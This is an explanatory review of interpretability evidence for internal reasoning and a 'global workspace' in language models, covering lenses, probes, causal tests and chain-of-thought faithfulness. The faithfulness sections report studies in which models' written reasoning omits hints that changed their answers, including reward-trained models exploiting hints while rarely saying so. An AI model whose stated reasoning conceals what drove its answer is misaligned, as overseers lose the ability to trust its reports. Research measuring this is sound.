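# What counts as evidence of internal reasoning or a global workspace in a language model

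## The claims and what each would require

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Users see the prompt, the answer and sometimes a written chain of reasoning. Some interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside the network, now make two claims about it. One is that a model can reason in steps it never writes down. The other is that a small part of its internal activity works like a "global workspace", which in one theory of consciousness makes information available across the human brain.

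Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, make a long experimental case that language models reason internally and have a global workspace. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5, with key results checked on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Each claim has weaker and stronger readings, and the weaker ones need far less evidence.

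### From tokens to a prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. For each token in the prompt the model starts with a vector (a long list of numbers) that encodes little more than which token it is. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a part called the MLP, which carries out a computation at each position separately. Both parts add their results to the vector that is already there. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If h(n) is the vector at one position after layer n, then roughly

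h(n) = h(n−1) + what attention adds + what the MLP adds.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. A standard function then turns the scores into probabilities. One run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. To produce a whole sentence, the software repeatedly picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

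Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly completes the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If the model gets to 8 by working out that the animal is a spider and then retrieving how many legs spiders have, it computes an intermediate result without writing it. This would require an earlier layer to add a pattern representing "spider" to the residual stream and a later layer to use it.

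The definition has two requirements, computing and using, and a model could fail either one and still output 8. Its training text probably often mentions webs near eight-legged things, so it may have learned a direct association from "webs" and "legs" to 8, without computing "spider". Or it may compute "spider" but not use it, because the direct association produces the answer. The output is the same in every case, so the answer alone is not enough to determine which one occurred.

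Each layer runs once in a forward pass, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a model can carry out in that pass. Computing (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 takes three dependent steps (21, then 42, then 49), which fit easily. For a much longer chain, the model has to write intermediate results as tokens and read them at later positions. Later positions can also use unwritten results from earlier positions through attention, provided an earlier layer computed them.

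### The theory and its five properties

In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited from outside experts, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues trace the workspace idea to Bernard Baars. Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, for functions such as vision, language and movement, which work fast, in parallel and largely in isolation. The workspace connects them. It holds very little at a time and broadcasts whatever enters it to all the processors at once, so that a person can talk about it, keep it in mind or combine it with something else. The small capacity would explain why people who are busy with one task can fail to see someone walk past in a gorilla suit.

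Dehaene and Naccache worked with Jean-Pierre Changeux to turn this into a theory about neurons. They proposed that neurons with long-range connections, which are denser in the prefrontal, parietal and high-level temporal cortex, amplify one piece of content, sustain it through recurrent loops and share it across the cortex. This version also predicts "ignition", in which content enters the workspace suddenly, and either fully or not at all. Not every neuroscientist accepts the theory, and Gurnee and colleagues use it for comparison without treating it as settled.

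The claim that a system has access to information is separate from the claim that it has subjective experience, because a system could make information available for reasoning and report without experiencing anything. The experiments on language models measure only access.

A transformer has no cortex and no loops within a forward pass, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for the functions of a workspace instead of its anatomy. They asked whether some subset of a model's internal vectors shares five properties with people's consciously accessible thoughts.

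The researchers began with verbal report. People can put accessible thoughts into words on request, and psychologists have long relied on this as their main sign of conscious access. To test the model, the researchers prompt it to think of a sport, or an item from one of thirteen other categories, and then name it. They check whether the model's internal state just before the name already contains it, and whether changing that state changes the name.

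Directed modulation is control over what occupies the workspace. For example, a person can think about lemons while washing the dishes. The equivalent test for a model is to tell it to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copies a sentence about a crooked painting, and check whether representations of citrus appear in its internal states during the copying.

The spider prompt tests for internal reasoning, which requires the content to serve as a step towards an answer. Flexible generalisation requires more, because many different operations must be able to use the same content. The model should be able to use one vector for France to give the capital, the language and the continent, and replacing it with the vector for China should change all three answers to match.

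The last property is selectivity. Most of what a brain does needs no conscious access, and most of what a model does should likewise need no workspace. One test uses a passage in Spanish. The model should need the workspace to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but not to continue the passage in Spanish, even though continuing it also requires the model to register the language.

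The five properties do not count equally as evidence. Gurnee and colleagues found their candidate vectors with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which ranks words by how much an internal state raises the chance that the model will say them, now or later. Vectors selected this way will show some link to verbal report by construction, as the researchers point out. The other four properties do not follow from how they chose the vectors, so tests of those properties could count against the workspace claim.

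### A set, a stream or a workspace

Even if some vectors have all five properties, it does not follow that the model contains a workspace. Another invited commentary is by Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, researchers at Eleos AI Research and Rethink Priorities who study whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status. They distinguish three claims.

The weakest claim is that the model has a privileged set of representations that it can report, call up on instruction and reason with, while most of its representations are not accessible in this way. To support this, an experimenter has to find several of these properties in the same representations. The experimenter also has to compare them with representations outside the set, because the set would not be privileged if any representation of a concept, inside or outside it, could drive the report equally well. Butlin and his co-authors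 think the published results strongly support this claim.

The next claim is that these representations form a single stream. Something has to hold them together, such as shared mechanisms for letting content in and for passing it on. Butlin and his co-authors contrast this with a mere set of representations, in which some might be accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing. The two groups would hardly influence each other and would share no mechanisms, but each would still pass tests of report and reasoning.

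Evidence for a stream therefore has to concern the relations between contents. Contents should compete for limited room in the stream, and what it already holds should affect what enters next. All of its contents should also share some effects that nothing else has. Gurnee and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind. For example, they found attention heads (separate units within a layer's attention mechanism) that carry J-lens content between positions more strongly and faithfully than comparable heads carry other content. Butlin and his co-authors find this suggestive but inconclusive, because the scores are averages and a given head might carry only a fragment of the content. They also raise a circularity problem. The J-lens picks out vectors with large effects on later output, so we should partly expect wide influence from any vectors it finds, even if they have nothing else in common.

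The strongest claim is that the stream is a workspace in the theory's full sense, which adds up to four conditions:

- Modules: the system has specialised subsystems that do sophisticated work of their own in parallel.
- Bottleneck: the workspace that connects them has limited capacity, so that information has to pass through selective attention.
- Global broadcast: information in the workspace goes to all the modules.
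- State-dependent selection: what enters next depends on what the workspace holds now, which lets it direct the modules through a complex task.

Modules are the hardest of these to find in a transformer. Gurnee and colleagues say that they have no evidence of clearly separate modules outside the J-lens vectors, and a model may instead consist of many circuits that overlap to varying degrees. This makes global broadcast hard to define. In the theory's account of the brain, a message reaches every module, so even a computation that does not use the message sits inside a module that received it. Without modules, "broadcast" can only mean that a vector influences many later computations, which is what the experiments measure. State-dependent selection is also unresolved, because nobody has yet identified the mechanism that puts content among the accessible vectors.

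Researchers disagree, or at least differ in emphasis, about how much the missing pieces matter. Dehaene and Naccache regard the anatomical differences as largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information in the way that consciousness requires, although they list the absence of self-sustaining recurrent activity as a key difference from the brain. Butlin and his co-authors accept the term "global workspace" for the finding, and they allow that the theory's division into neat modules may be idealised even for people. But they want to stop people from inferring the strongest claim from the weakest because the two share a name.

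Another gap affects all three claims: the J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only name concepts that have a token of their own. Butlin and his co-authors suppose that a model might have a true workspace, which they call the W-space, built from concepts such as "sheepdog" that may have no single token. The vectors that the J-lens finds would then only approximate the W-space, missing some of its contents and including others that do not belong. It is therefore easier to show that something in a model works as a workspace than to show that the J-lens has found the workspace's boundaries.

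### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Claims can be ranked by their strength and, separately, by the kind of evidence behind them. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions to interpretability. The ladder has three levels, and evidence from a lower level does not justify a claim on a higher one. The paper's example is refusal, where a model either declines a harmful request or complies. Let y stand for the outcome and h for some internal state.

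At the level of association, a researcher observes the model without intervening and tests whether the internal state h is associated with refusal y over many prompts, meaning that p(y | h) differs from p(y). A positive result shows that someone outside the model can decode refusal from h, but not that the model uses h to decide, since an earlier layer might encode a different concept that affects both h and y.

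At the level of intervention, the researcher sets h to a chosen value h′, lets the rest of the pass run, and compares p(y | do(h := h′)) with p(y). The "do" marks that the experimenter set the value instead of leaving the model to compute it. If refusals become more frequent, then changing h changes refusal, on average, under the conditions of the test. Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding that h is *the* refusal mechanism. Several pathways through a network can produce the same behaviour, so a successful edit shows that changing h is sufficient to change the outcome, but h may not be necessary for that outcome, and other edits may have the same effect.

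A counterfactual concerns one run that has already happened. A particular jailbreak prompt got the model to comply; would it have refused if h had been different and all else had stayed as it was? Pearl's procedure for such questions has three steps:

1. Use the record of the run to infer the background factors that led to this outcome.
2. Change h.
3. Work out the new outcome with those background factors held fixed.

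In activation patching, a standard technique, a researcher copies an internal state from one run into another. This carries out only the middle step. The other two steps need a model of which variables cause which. Joshi and colleagues therefore count patching as interventional evidence, even if papers that use it describe their results in terms of counterfactuals.

Researchers can run the same prompt through the same weights twice, changing only one vector, and no background factor obviously differs between the runs. This seems enough to support a counterfactual claim about the raw numbers in that vector. But the claims people care about concern concepts, and an edit that targets one concept can also alter others or change how later layers process everything else. Joshi and colleagues leave open when patching amounts to a true counterfactual in a transformer.

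In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 research papers, about half could be read as claiming more than the method could support. In a typical case, a classifier predicts a property from a model's internal states, and the paper reports that the model "encodes" the property. Language models annotated the claims with some human checking, and the papers were not a formal sample, so "about half" is a rough indication at best.

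### The spider on both scales

Gurnee and colleagues report that "spider" appears in the J-lens readout at intermediate layers while the model processes the prompt about webs. This association is equally consistent with two-step reasoning, in which the model uses "spider" to reach its answer, and with the model computing "spider" but never using it.

The researchers then exchanged the vector for "spider" with the vector for "ant", and the model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. This intervention makes it hard to believe that the "spider" vector was idle for this prompt, because something in the edited directions evidently affects the answer. The swap shows that the new content was enough to redirect the answer, but not that the original 8 depended on "spider", since the direct association from webs to eight legs might have produced 8 anyway. Testing that dependence would mean removing "spider"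 without adding "ant".

The counterfactual question is whether it would have done so on that very run. Answering this requires specifying what stays fixed. For instance, later layers might work out "spider" again from the word "webs", and the answer depends on whether the hypothetical case allows that.

The leg-count example tests one property of one content. To count as a member of a privileged set, the spider vector would also have to control the reply when the prompt asks which animal spins webs, appear when the model is told to think about spiders, and be used to answer questions about diet or habitat as well as legs. The model should also be able to do some routine task that draws on the same information, perhaps continuing a story about a spider, without using the vector. A stream would require "spider" to enter and leave by the same routes as unrelated contents, such as the 21 in the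 arithmetic example. A full workspace would also require separate modules that these contents could reach.

The table crosses the two scales for this one example.

| Claim | Association | Intervention | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | "Spider" appears in the readout when the model counts the legs, names the animal or follows an instruction to think about it | Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes all of those answers, while routine continuation stays the same | On this run, with all else fixed, the answer would not have been 8 without "spider" |
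| Unified stream | When "spider" is present, fewer unrelated contents are | Disabling one mechanism removes "spider" and unrelated contents alike; forcing other contents in keeps "spider" out | On this run, "spider" would have stayed out if other content had already filled the stream |
| Full workspace | Traces of "spider" turn up in every module once it has entered | Blocking the broadcast cuts every module off from "spider", while each continues its own work | On this run, a given module would have done something different if the workspace had held "ant" |

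The change from 8 to 6 belongs in the middle cell of the top row but covers only part of it, because each of the other uses of "spider" in that cell needs its own swap.

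## Answers and written reasoning as evidence

Exchanging "spider" for "ant" requires access to the vectors inside the network. Many studies of internal reasoning lack that access and have to rely on what the model writes. Some use only the model's answers to test whether it could have reached them without an unwritten step. Others test whether the reasoning a model writes before it answers reflects what produced the answer.

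### Two-hop answers and their shortcuts

A two-hop question can be answered by using one fact to find another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. A model that answers "Yoko Ono" straight away may have identified Lennon internally, but it may instead have learned a direct association from the song to her, or be guessing the most famous wife of a musician.

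Before counting successes on two-hop questions, researchers try to remove those a model can answer without combining the two facts. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) used 82,020 two-hop queries built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is". The researchers also ran the queries with the starting point, here "Imagine", missing. If the model still answered "Yoko Ono", it did not need the song, and they removed the question. This check catches popular guesses but misses a direct link from "Imagine" to Yoko Ono, because the shortened query no longer mentions the song. Another check keeps the song and leaves out "performer". The experiments in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) used both checks and counted only questions for which the model knew each fact separately. Even so, the researchers would not confidently attribute the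 remaining successes to two-hop reasoning, since the model might have memorised the answer or used another shortcut.

Yang, Kassner and colleagues address memorisation more directly in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* by excluding questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training text. One of their example questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. If her name often appeared near "United States" in a model's training text, the model could answer correctly without working out the year. This check is limited because it requires knowing what was in the training text, which developers of commercial models rarely disclose.

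Wrong answers also show that a model can know each fact a question requires and still fail to combine them. In *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark of multi-hop questions, models that had to answer directly got the full question right only about 60% of the time on questions where they got every single hop right. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that a model often correctly retrieves an intermediate entity such as "spider", but its higher layers then fail to use it.

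### How many steps fit in one pass

Artificial puzzles mostly avoid the problem of memorised facts. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a star-shaped graph, in which several branches of equal length run out from a central node. The prompt gives the links and the node at the end of one branch, and the model has to output the first node of that branch. No local feature distinguishes the right branch from the others, so the model has to follow links between the end and the centre. With five branches, a random guess is right one time in five.

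Xu and colleagues trained a small eight-layer transformer from scratch, and it handled branches of up to three nodes. GPT-4o and the open model Qwen3-32B reached five after fine-tuning (further training on the task). GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model that outsiders cannot fine-tune, reached seven with only worked examples in the prompt and its hidden reasoning switched off. Newer models may go further. Xu and colleagues call these three, five and seven latent steps, although tracing a seven-node branch from its end back to its first node requires following six links.

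To have "managed" a given depth, a model only had to beat guessing for at least one of the five branch counts tested. The statistical threshold is strict (a 1 in 100,000 chance that guessing would do as well), but the model may beat guessing by only a little. Seven steps is therefore the greatest depth at which GPT-5.4 shows any sign of the ability, and it may still get many seven-step puzzles wrong.

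The ceiling also depends on training. Models trained directly on puzzles of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, yet some models trained on five-step puzzles could then solve puzzles of up to eight. Earlier researchers mixed easy and hard puzzles in training and got small transformers to handle at least 15 steps in one pass. So the layers can carry out much longer chains than a model tends to learn when its only feedback is whether the final answer was right. When allowed to write out the steps, models learned 20-step puzzles within 20 training updates.

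This is about the best evidence for internal reasoning that answers alone can give, because the design leaves so few other ways to succeed, but it still does not identify the intermediate results. Xu and colleagues found that successful versions of their small transformer concentrated attention on the path back from the target when there were three or more branches, but not when there were two. They suggest that with two branches the model could instead follow either one outwards and, if it ended in the wrong place, pick the other. Both methods give the same correct answer through different intermediate results.

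*What Can't Jev Decide?* (2026) reports a similar limit on everyday tasks for models that make a decision in a single forward pass. These models did well on items that need no written steps and made most of their errors on items that do. Open models with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got 62–70% of the harder items right, and models with 4 or 9 billion got 53–60%. The 9-billion-parameter version scored 90.1% on the real-task items whether or not it started from a model trained in written reasoning. Such training seems to help only when the model writes.

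*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) points out that an answer of m tokens takes m passes, so limiting a model to a few tokens only approximates a single pass. With commercial models, researchers also have to trust that the "no reasoning" setting turns off all hidden text.

### The hint test

Most current models write out steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought. Reasoning faithfulness is how well those steps reflect what determined the answer. It is different from circuit faithfulness, which is a score for proposed mechanisms. Researchers can't compare the text with a full record of the computation, so they introduce a known influence on the answer and check whether the text mentions it.

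The usual procedure starts with a multiple-choice question. The model answers it once as it stands and once with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option C. If the answer moves to C, the researchers count the answer as influenced. A judge, which may be a keyword search or another language model, then reads the written reasoning and decides whether it acknowledges the hint. The raw score is

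F = influenced answers that acknowledge the hint ÷ all influenced answers.

Some answers would have moved to C anyway, because even a small change to a prompt can tip a close decision. These cases make the score look too low, since the model had no influence to acknowledge. Switches to the other options allow a rough correction. Let p be the share of questions on which the answer moves to the hinted option, q the share on which it moves to any other new option, and n the number of options. If chance switches spread evenly, each of the n − 2 other options receives q/(n − 2) of them, and so does the hinted option. The share of influenced answers that the hint really caused is then

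α = 1 − q / ((n − 2) × p),

and the corrected score is F/α, with a maximum of 1.

In a hypothetical test of 100 four-option questions, adding a hint moves 30 answers to the hinted option and 10 to the two remaining options. Chance accounts for about 5 switches to each of those two, so it probably accounts for about 5 of the 30 switches to the hinted option too, leaving about 25 caused by the hint. If 10 written explanations acknowledge the hint, the raw score is 10/30, or 33%, and the corrected score is 10/25, or 40%.

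The correction is unstable when the hint has little effect. If only 8 answers move to the hinted option and 2 of them acknowledge the hint, the raw score is 25% and the corrected score is 67%. One more acknowledgement would raise the corrected score to 100%. The correction also assumes that chance switches are spread evenly across the options, which is not true if the hinted option was already the model's second choice.

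The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025). As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Chen and colleagues put six types of hint into questions from two standard tests, MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and gave them to two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of steps. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When reinforcement learning (training by reward) made a model exploit hints more often, its written reasoning mentioned this in under 2% of cases.

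Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions and added hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. Across 41,832 runs, 10,276 answers moved to the hinted option. In these cases, Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint least often (39.7%) and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often (89.9%). These rates are not corrected for answers that switched by chance. Models acknowledged the hint in 35.5% of influenced cases when it was presented as their own previous answer, and in 79.4% when it was an illicitly obtained answer key.

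DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost double the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young gives several possible reasons: his hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The result also depends on which text the judge reads. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers that a user would see.

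*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports similar omissions on naturally worded prompts without planted hints. This matters because a model might treat artificial hints differently from the influences it meets in normal use. Models showed systematic biases that their explanations never mentioned, and some used clearly illogical steps in their reasoning. These failures were less common in reasoning models but still occurred.

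### The same text under different judges

In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young gave the same 10,276 cases to three judges. A keyword search scored 74.4% of them as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to decide the cases that the search had missed raised this to 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 on its own gave 69.7%. (The keyword figure needs some care, because the paper's scores for the separate hint types average out to about 82%.)

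The judges' results differed most on hints attributed to a professor. The keyword search with the panel found acknowledgement in 97.3% of those cases, and Sonnet found it in 53.9%. A typical explanation mentions that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The keyword search passes this explanation because it contains "professor suggested". Sonnet fails it because the criterion was that the text treat the hint as a reason for the answer, and this text presents the answer as the result of independent analysis.

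The choice of judge also changed the rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the keyword search with the panel and seventh under Sonnet. The first method measures whether the text mentions the hint, while Sonnet measures whether it states that the answer depended on the hint. Both are reasonable things to measure, but percentages from papers that used different judges cannot show that one model is more faithful than another.

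Young had no human labels to check the judges against. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, compared automatic measures with human annotations of faithfulness. Each measure's score was the probability that it would rate a random unfaithful explanation as more suspicious than a random faithful one, so chance is 0.5. Simply flagging every wrong answer as suspicious scored 0.696, matching or beating every purpose-built metric. A language model acting as judge scored 0.782. Wrong answers accounted for 69% of the unfaithful explanations, but among wrong answers alone, no metric did detectably better than chance, and the judge's score fell to 0.679. A method that seems to detect unfaithfulness may therefore mostly be detecting wrong answers.

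Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint test because an explanation can leave out one influence and still describe others correctly. They would call such an explanation incomplete but not unfaithful. At least 80% of the explanations from three small models counted as unfaithful under the hint test. In one of several other tests on the same explanations, the researchers trained the model to forget a single written step and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the explanations they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten.

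Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned the hint was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. With hints in hidden metadata, extra samples barely raised this chance. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the increase with more samples as a sign that the explanations are incomplete. That is plausible, but a mention in the sixteenth sample shows only that the model can produce one, and doesn't make the first explanation more accurate.

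More tellingly, they found that even when the text never mentions a hint, part of the hint's effect on the answer passes through the written steps. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to write arguments for C, and those arguments might then lead it to choose C. The steps would have contributed to the answer but left out why the model wrote them.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the steps

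Researchers can also alter the written steps, rather than plant a hint, and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight multiple-choice tasks. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked the model for an answer. In another, they inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.

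For each test they plotted how often the answer matched the original against how much of the original reasoning remained, and used the area above the curve as a score. Zero means that the change never affected the answer. Results for four of the tasks show how much the scores varied:

| Task | Score when truncating | Score when adding a mistake | Accuracy without steps | Accuracy with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
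| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Written reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. On LogiQA, the written steps often affected the answer but barely improved accuracy, which shows that a model can depend on its written steps without benefiting much from them.

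Two more tests checked whether written reasoning helps for some reason other than its content. When the steps were replaced with rows of dots, the model had just as many extra tokens to compute over, but accuracy did not rise. When another model reworded the steps, accuracy stayed about the same, so the exact phrasing probably did not carry a hidden code. Both tests used a model from 2023, and newer models may make better use of meaningless tokens.

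Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, writing out the reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. They concluded that reasoning becomes less faithful as models get larger and more capable, at least beyond a certain size.

That conclusion has not held up well as a general rule. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, pointed out that a weak model may tend to pick certain answer letters. If it nearly always picks A, its answers with and without steps will mostly match, whatever the steps contain. When they corrected for this, the smaller models looked much less unfaithful. Accuracy also accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score, so it is doubtful that the score measures faithfulness at all.

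Recent results on model size depend on the test. Across Young's 12 models, the number of active parameters accounted for only 7% of the variation in hint scores, and two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3% and 81.0%. Truncation tests still show something like the older pattern. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models depended less on the last part of their written reasoning than smaller ones did. The researchers could not tell whether this was because larger models had memorised more answers or because they were better at finishing the reasoning internally.

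The effect of truncation also depends heavily on where the reasoning is cut. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated the model's answer at the end of every written step. Reasoning models typically made several temporary guesses, then settled on a stable answer, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. The remaining steps did not change the probability of that answer. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. An explanation can therefore contain steps that decide the answer, followed by many that have no effect on it.

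### What the scores leave open about internal reasoning

A model can score low and still have reasoned internally. On ARC Easy, the model in Lanham and colleagues' study was right 96% of the time with no written steps, so cutting the steps could hardly have changed much. The truncation score would be close to zero whether the model recalled each answer directly or worked it out over several layers. With a low hint score, the hint changed the answer without being mentioned, so the network must have processed it, but that processing could have been an elaborate inference or little more than copying a letter from the prompt. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to see the model's real reasoning process.

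A high score means that cutting or corrupting the written steps changes the answer, so the model is using its own text. When it writes "4 + 17 = 21" and then multiplies by 2, the 21 is in the text, so it does not count as an unwritten intermediate result. The network still has to compute the 21 before writing it and read it back afterwards, but a truncation score doesn't show which layers or vectors do this.

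A high hint score is even weaker evidence about what happens inside the network. The professor's opinion is in the prompt, and a model can repeat it without any access to what caused its answer. Someone who had read the prompt and seen the answer change could write the same explanation without knowing anything about the network.

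## Reading internal states: probes and lenses

Even a perfect score for written reasoning would not show which layers produced the answer. To find out, researchers use methods that translate the network's internal vectors into labels or words without changing those vectors. A probe tests for one property that the researcher picks in advance. A lens ranks every token in the model's vocabulary, so it can reveal words that the researcher didn't expect.

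### What a probe learns

A linear probe is a small classifier. To test whether a model registers the language of a passage, a researcher might run it on 1,000 passages, half of them in Spanish, and record the residual stream vector h at one layer for each passage. The researcher then looks for a vector w and a number b such that

p(Spanish | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out high for the Spanish passages and low for the rest. The language model's own weights stay fixed throughout. If the probe then gets 95% right on passages that played no part in the fitting, a weighted sum of the numbers at that layer is enough to tell Spanish from other languages.

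Even so, the model itself may not use those numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper about false discoveries in the field, cites earlier work by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who showed that probes can pick up features that the model carries along from its input but does not use. A probe for "spider" could succeed on the prompt about webs even if the model never makes the first of the two hops, from "webs" to "spider". The vector for "webs" is already in the residual stream, and the probe can make that hop itself by learning during fitting that "webs" goes with the label "spider".

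### Shuffled labels, control tasks and random networks

The simplest control is to shuffle the labels, so that passages are labeled "Spanish" at random, and fit the probe again. Repeating this many times shows what scores chance alone can produce. The control doesn't show where the information came from, though, and a probe for a property that is obvious from the words of the input will easily beat those scores.

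John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a stricter test, the control task, in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. No language model could have learned these labels beforehand, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them during its own training. Subtracting the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task shows how much better it does than memorising would allow.

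Another control is to run the same analysis on a network with the same design but random weights. This network has learned nothing, but it still gives each word its own vector, and its layers scramble those vectors without destroying the information in them. A probe trained on this network's vectors for film reviews can therefore learn that the scrambled version of "terrible" goes with a bad review.

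*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 brain-imaging study. Researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which indicated that parts of its brain responded to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance. The AI paper reproduces the mistake with a randomly initialised version of BERT, an older language model, by correlating its internal states with the sentiment of 300 film reviews. Some of the correlations are nominally significant. This mistake is easy to fix, because a standard correction for multiple tests would remove those correlations.

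In the harder cases, a result is far above chance but no better than a random network would give. For these the paper uses a direct test. With B random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. If four of them matched the trained network, the value would be 5/101, or about 0.05.

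The paper applies the test to three kinds of probe. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT easily beat random guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the 100 random versions. The later layers did score somewhat higher than the random versions, so there may be a real difference that the test could not confirm. For parts of speech, only the middle layers scored above the random versions. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already in the vectors for the individual words and survives passing through random layers.

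The remaining probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using Pythia-160m, a small open model. The random versions kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, while trained layers raised it above 45% by a small but statistically very clear amount. Most of the probe's accuracy therefore does not depend on computation in the layers, though an impressive-looking map of its predictions could suggest otherwise.

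Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's internal states from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method also finds apparently interpretable features in randomly initialised transformers, which have learned nothing. The dictionary can pick up structure that comes from the text itself. A feature with a sensible label is therefore weak evidence that the model computed the concept.

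If a probe is more accurate on a trained network than on a random one, that is better evidence, because it shows that training added something. The evidence is still only association, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder, so it doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds.

### Two lenses that came first

The logit lens needs no labels and no fitting. It takes the fixed matrix that a transformer applies to its last vector, called the unembedding W_U, and applies it to a vector from a middle layer instead:

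logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h)),

where "norm" rescales the vector and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is what the model would predict if all the remaining layers added nothing. This works reasonably well late in the network, where little remains to be added. Earlier layers seem to arrange their information differently, and reading them with the final matrix often gives gibberish.

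The tuned lens is meant to correct for this. For each layer, researchers fit a map that brings the readout as close as possible to the model's final prediction. But a lens can predict the answer well without revealing the steps that lead to it. Suppose a middle layer represents "Mars" and some sign that the answer should be a colour. The model may not have computed "red" yet, but "red" is the best guess about the final output, so the fitting process favours a lens that outputs it.

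In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared both methods with their own Jacobian lens. One of their prompts has "Mars" as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer. The layer numbers below are percentages of the network's depth.

| Lens | What it applies before the unembedding | Top readouts on the "Mars" prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Fragments such as "vah" below layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
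| Tuned lens | A map fitted to match the final prediction | "red" from layer 38 onward |
| Jacobian lens | The average effect of a small change on the final vectors | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

In the first third of the network, the tuned lens outperformed the logit lens almost entirely because it adds a constant to every vector. There, it predicted common outputs almost regardless of the input.

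### Deriving the Jacobian lens

The J-lens starts from a small change. Take the residual stream vector h at layer ℓ and token position t, and nudge it slightly. The later layers carry the nudge forward, and the final vector changes at position t and at every position after it. For a small enough nudge δ, the change in the final vector at position t′ is approximately

change in h(final, t′) ≈ [∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)] · δ.

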